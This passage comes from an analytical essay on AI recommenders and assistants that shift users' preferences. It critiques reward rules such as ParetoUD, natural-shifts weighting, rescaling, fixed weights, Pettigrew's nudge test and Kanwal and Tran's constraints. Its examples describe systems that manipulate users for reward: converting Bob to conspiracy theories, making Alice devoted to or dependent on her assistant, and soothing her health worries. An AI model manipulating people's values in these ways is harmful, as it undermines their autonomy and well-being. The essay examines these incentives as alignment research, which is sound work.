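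Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but not everyone. A news site that plans only one step ahead has a reason to use clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose it chooses one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can come to choose videos as if it were planning the whole session.

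### Requiring that no self is worse off

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called *ParetoUD*, in which UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Let π be a policy, meaning a plan for how the system acts in every situation, and let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of all the steps under π, with self θ judging every one of them. A policy satisfies ParetoUD if it meets two conditions:

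- *Unambiguous desirability.* EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.
- *Pareto efficiency.* Among the policies that meet the first condition, there is no π′ with EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) for every reachable θ and EU_θ(π′) > EU_θ(π) for at least one.

The first condition lets every reachable self veto any option it likes less than the no-action baseline. The second applies the ordinary Pareto criterion to the remaining options. Neither condition requires measuring the selves' preferences on a common scale.

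Natural Bob loses 110 every time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so he vetoes every policy that ever shows one, which leaves only inaction. Converted Bob would hate inaction, but he can't veto the baseline. If the baseline were instead to always show the theories, converted Bob would lose 200 at every step without them, so he would veto every policy except showing them constantly. Natural Bob therefore gets his way because of the baseline we chose, not because the two selves' ratings favour him.

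That choice is often unclear. A news site has to show something, so it can't do nothing. For their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take the baseline to be the ordinary news that a site ranking stories by readers' votes might show, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For someone who has used an assistant for years, doing nothing could mean that the assistant goes silent today or that she never had it. The difference matters if she has come to depend on it, because all her selves might then dread its silence, and almost anything it did would be an improvement on that. An assistant that reset its baseline every morning could expand what it is allowed to do by making her more dependent.

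ParetoUD sometimes requires action. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. A system can persuade Taylor to take up either career. The cook would rank cooking first and the teacher would rank teaching first, but all of Taylor's reachable selves rank being stuck last. Inaction meets the first condition and fails the second, while persuading Taylor either way meets both. The rule doesn't determine which career the system should choose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that further work might find a fair way to divide the gains among the selves. Without one, the system could settle Taylor's career on irrelevant grounds, such as which college advertises with its developer.

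### What happens as the system becomes more powerful

Carroll and colleagues note that adding a self to the list makes unambiguous desirability harder to achieve. We can extend their point by comparing this with how adding a self affects an average. Suppose Alice's assistant can either do nothing or encourage her to join a walking group. It then learns how to make her devoted to talking to it, which gives it a third option.

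| Self | Nothing | Walking group | Devotion to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present Alice | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Alice the walker | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Alice the devotee | 9 | 2 | 30 |

Before the assistant learns this skill, the devotee isn't reachable. The other two selves both prefer the walking group to nothing, so neither vetoes it. The walking group also has the best average over realised selves, 7.5 compared with 5. Once the devotee becomes reachable, she vetoes the walking group and present Alice vetoes devotion, so the assistant can only do nothing. An assistant that maximised the average would now make Alice a devotee, because devotion averages (1 + 30)/2 = 15.5.

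This happens in general. Suppose the system gains new actions that make new selves reachable, while the baseline stays the same. Every old policy must now satisfy the new selves as well as the earlier ones, so some that passed before may fail, and none that failed before can pass. The average for an old policy doesn't change, because it depends only on the selves that exist under that policy. The system can still choose the old policy with the best average, and it may now have a better option, so the best available average may rise but can't fall.

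This result has limits. A new policy may please every self, old and new, and so pass the unanimity test. ParetoUD's second condition also gets weaker as selves are added, because it becomes harder for one policy to dominate another. And the result for averages doesn't hold if all reachable selves judge every option, since new selves would then change the scores of old options. A rising average isn't always a bad sign. A good teacher, for example, also produces selves who rate their lives more highly than any earlier self could. But we can't use the average to tell the teacher from the assistant that makes Alice a devotee.

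Planning further ahead has a similar effect to having more power. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about settings with two preference states, no randomness and no way back from the second state to the first. It covers a system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step and adds up the scores. If some policy that moves the person to the second state has a higher long-run average score than any policy that doesn't, the system will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Over enough steps, the later gains outweigh any fixed loss to the first self.

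### Three ways to repair the average

An average fails in Bob's case because the system can produce selves who approve of what it does. One possible repair is to weight each self by the probability that it would exist without the system. Carroll and colleagues call a rule of this kind the *natural shifts reward*. It values the step at time *t* by

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π₀) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where P(θ_t = θ | π₀) is the chance that the person would be in state θ at that time if the system did nothing. Without the system, Bob keeps his natural preferences, so converted Bob has no weight and the system leaves him alone. The devoted Alice would have no weight either.

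This removes the incentive to create selves who are easy to please, but the system may still change people as a means to something else. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, even though he would be unhappy as one and dislike it. He won't try without encouragement. Without the system he would stay ambitious, so his ambitious self gets all the weight, and the system should push him into poetry and keep him there. The unhappy poet's preferences get no weight, because only the system could have created that self.

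The repair can also lead the system to convert Bob for certain when he was only at risk of converting. Suppose Bob had a chance *p* of being a conspiracy theorist at each step even without the system. Showing him the theories would convert him for certain and be worth −100(1 − *p*) + 100*p* per step, while doing nothing would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. The system should therefore show him the theories if *p* is above 11/31, or about 35 per cent. Carroll and colleagues also find that a system that replans at every step from Bob's current state would keep him converted if he already was. And if someone could recover from an illness only with the system's help, the rule would give her recovered self no weight.

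Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule that forbids the system from changing the probability of any preference state. This rule protects Derek, but in most of their examples it leaves the system nothing to do.

Another repair is Peitler and Schlag's rule, which rescales each self's ratings of the available options to run from 0 to 1. Natural Bob then rates inaction 1 and conversion 0, and converted Bob does the reverse. Over ten steps, inaction averages 1 and conversion averages 0.9, because the first self rates conversion 0. The system no longer gains by making Bob care more intensely, since no self can rate anything above 1.

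But the assistant can still gain by ending disagreements between selves. Suppose that over ten days Alice wants a healthy diet on odd days and fast food on even days, and each self scores its preferred diet 1 and the other 0. Serving either diet throughout averages 0.5. If the assistant soothes her health worries on the first day, so that all her later selves want fast food, serving fast food throughout averages 0.9. Rescaling therefore gives the assistant a reason to settle her conflict in whichever direction is easier.

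The version that uses every imaginable outcome, rather than only the available ones, is riskier still. Natural Bob can surely imagine something better than a day without conspiracy theories, so inaction would score less than 1. A system could then score higher than inaction by producing a self who couldn't imagine anything better than what the system was already doing, which is the effect of Bricker's complacency pill.

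The last repair is to fix the weights in advance. In the original sum, converted Bob gains influence with every extra step because each step adds another self who approves. Suppose instead that the first self has a weight of *w*, the later selves share the rest, and every self rates the whole course. Conversion is then worth −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*) per step, compared with 10 for inaction. The system converts Bob only if *w* is below 0.45, regardless of the number of steps.

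Fixed weights thus remove the incentive to create more later selves to outvote the first, but the system can still gain by making a later self approve more intensely. If it could make converted Bob value each step with conspiracy theories at 1,000, it would convert him unless *w* was at least 0.9. Combining fixed weights with rescaling would remove both incentives. Even then, the assistant would soothe Alice into eating fast food if her first self had less than 5/14 of the weight.

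Giving the first self all the weight would stop that too, but Derek would still become an unhappy poet, since his first self wants it. The system would also have a reason to stop people changing their minds. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the start and later gave up his theories, the system should convert him back under this rule. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who cares about her score and about delivering finished dishes. She would come to enjoy adding onions if she tried it. A robot that serves only her first preferences may block her way to the pot, because she would deliver fewer dishes once she liked onions. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone whose preferences the system has preserved may sincerely ask it to continue.

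### Nudges that change what people value

Governments already try to influence people's choices, so the literature on *nudges* raises some of the same questions. A nudge changes how someone presents a choice without removing any options, for example by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and no errors of reasoning. Paul and Sunstein later worried that a nudge could pass this test only because it had changed people's values. Pettigrew (2022) takes up this worry in *Nudging for changing selves*.

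His examples are two people whom the government might nudge to adopt a child. If either stays child-free, their values won't change. The table shows how they rate each life:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The happy parent doesn't want to adopt at first, but would be glad of the nudge afterwards. A rule requiring approval both before and after would allow the nudge for the unhappy parent, who would approve both times and then rate the life actually led at 12 instead of 120. Pettigrew thinks that nudge would be wrong.

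He proposes allowing the nudge only if the person's weighted averages before and after both favour it. Suppose each self gives itself three-quarters of the weight. Before adopting, the happy parent's average for being a parent is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. After adopting, it is 98. For the unhappy parent, the averages for being a parent are 99 before and 41 after, and both are below 120. So the government may nudge the happy parent but not the unhappy one.

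This test handles the second case well, but it approves the kind of nudge that worried Paul and Sunstein. Pettigrew first says that nudging the happy parent seems illegitimate, then accepts it because the later self gains so much. The present self would need about 97 per cent of the weight to prevent it. The test therefore has the same weakness as fixed weights. If Bob's present self has three-quarters of the weight, his conversion fails the test before the event, scoring −50 per step against 10 without it. If the system could raise converted Bob's rating from 100 to 1,000, the conversion would pass, scoring 175 against 10.

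The test also requires the nudger to know how much weight people give their other selves. Pettigrew suggests looking at what they say, how they have chosen in the past, and what similar people do. But many people have never settled on any weights, and he asks whether the government may nudge these people towards new values.

Pettigrew thinks the problem is who is doing the influencing. A government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same might apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life, which could include the developer of an assistant that many people rely on. The government would also be choosing people's ends for them, but he doesn't think a violation of *autonomy* explains what is wrong. Nobody chooses all their own ends, since families, friends and the media shape everyone.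 Many liberals therefore say that people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after thinking about them and about how they acquired them, as the happy parent would.

He allows a nudge if there is strong evidence that the person would have set the weights in a way that favoured it, both before and after the nudge. He thinks this rule limits the government enough, because the government can't give people preferences they wouldn't have formed themselves. The rule is a weaker limit on an assistant that has talked to someone every day for years, since the assistant may have helped shape what that person would choose.

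His argument about power has an advantage over the endorsement test when the influence is very effective. A system that can change Alice's values may also be able to change her opinion of its methods. Her endorsement would then be another result of its influence, but its power over her would still be a reason to object.

### Limiting how preferences change

Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers, so we need other information to tell them apart. We could look at *how* the system changes each of them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and that designers should therefore govern the process of change. In their proposal, a system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

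- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back at the end.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would be under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
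- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Bob's and Diana's cases differ in epistemic integrity. Conspiracy theories would presumably give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to work out needn't give Diana any. None of the rules in Bob's table could take that difference into account. Much of Bob's change is a change of belief, so we can judge it without favoring either self's preferences.

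A change in values that involves no false beliefs is a harder case. Suppose an assistant gradually made Aneri value conformity by choosing which true stories to show her. She would count as endorsing the change, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's final preferences. Paul and Sunstein worried about this same feature of Thaler and Sunstein's test. Aneri might also have less inner conflict than before. Unless the assistant was unsure what she wanted, bounded influence would have to provide most of the protection.

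That constraint has problems as it stands. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time *t* by

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π₀}[θ_t]),

which is the distance between the person's *expected* preference state under the system's policy and under the baseline. They require Δ(t) to stay below a fixed limit at every step, and its sum over all the steps to stay within a budget. Imagine placing political views on a scale from −1 to 1, with Bob at 0. A system that had an even chance of pushing him to either extreme would leave his expected position at 0, so it would use none of its budget while making sure that he became an extremist. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would catch this, because it compares the whole range of probabilities and not just the average.

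Kanwal and Tran also describe the limit on each step as a limit on the *speed* of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she moved since the last step. The limit usefully prevents slow drift beyond a certain point, but still allows a sudden jump to just below it. Because the gap counts against the budget at every step, a lasting improvement eventually uses up the budget. A gap of 0.1 would exhaust a budget of 5 after 50 steps, even if the person had learnt to be more patient.

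Comparing whole distributions and measuring change from one step to the next could probably fix these faults. Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. That is a fair complaint about Bob's case, but in Taylor's case inaction doesn't satisfy both conditions. Kanwal and Tran's own constraint also needs a baseline, which they let vary, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. But choosing the tutor assumes that the changes a tutor brings about are good. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and that deciding which changes count as improvements requires further value judgements.

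They also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure error and how strict each limit should be. They call the constraints "meta-preferences", but the designer chooses them, and the person might want different ones. Alice might welcome a large and rapid change she had asked for, and object to a small one made without her knowledge. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly either, because its selves evaluate the system's actions but not the change from one preference state to another. They suggest letting people evaluate those changes too. Alice could then tell her assistant that it may change her mind with arguments but not with flattery. A later Alice might withdraw that instruction, and the assistant would need to know whether its own flattery was the reason.
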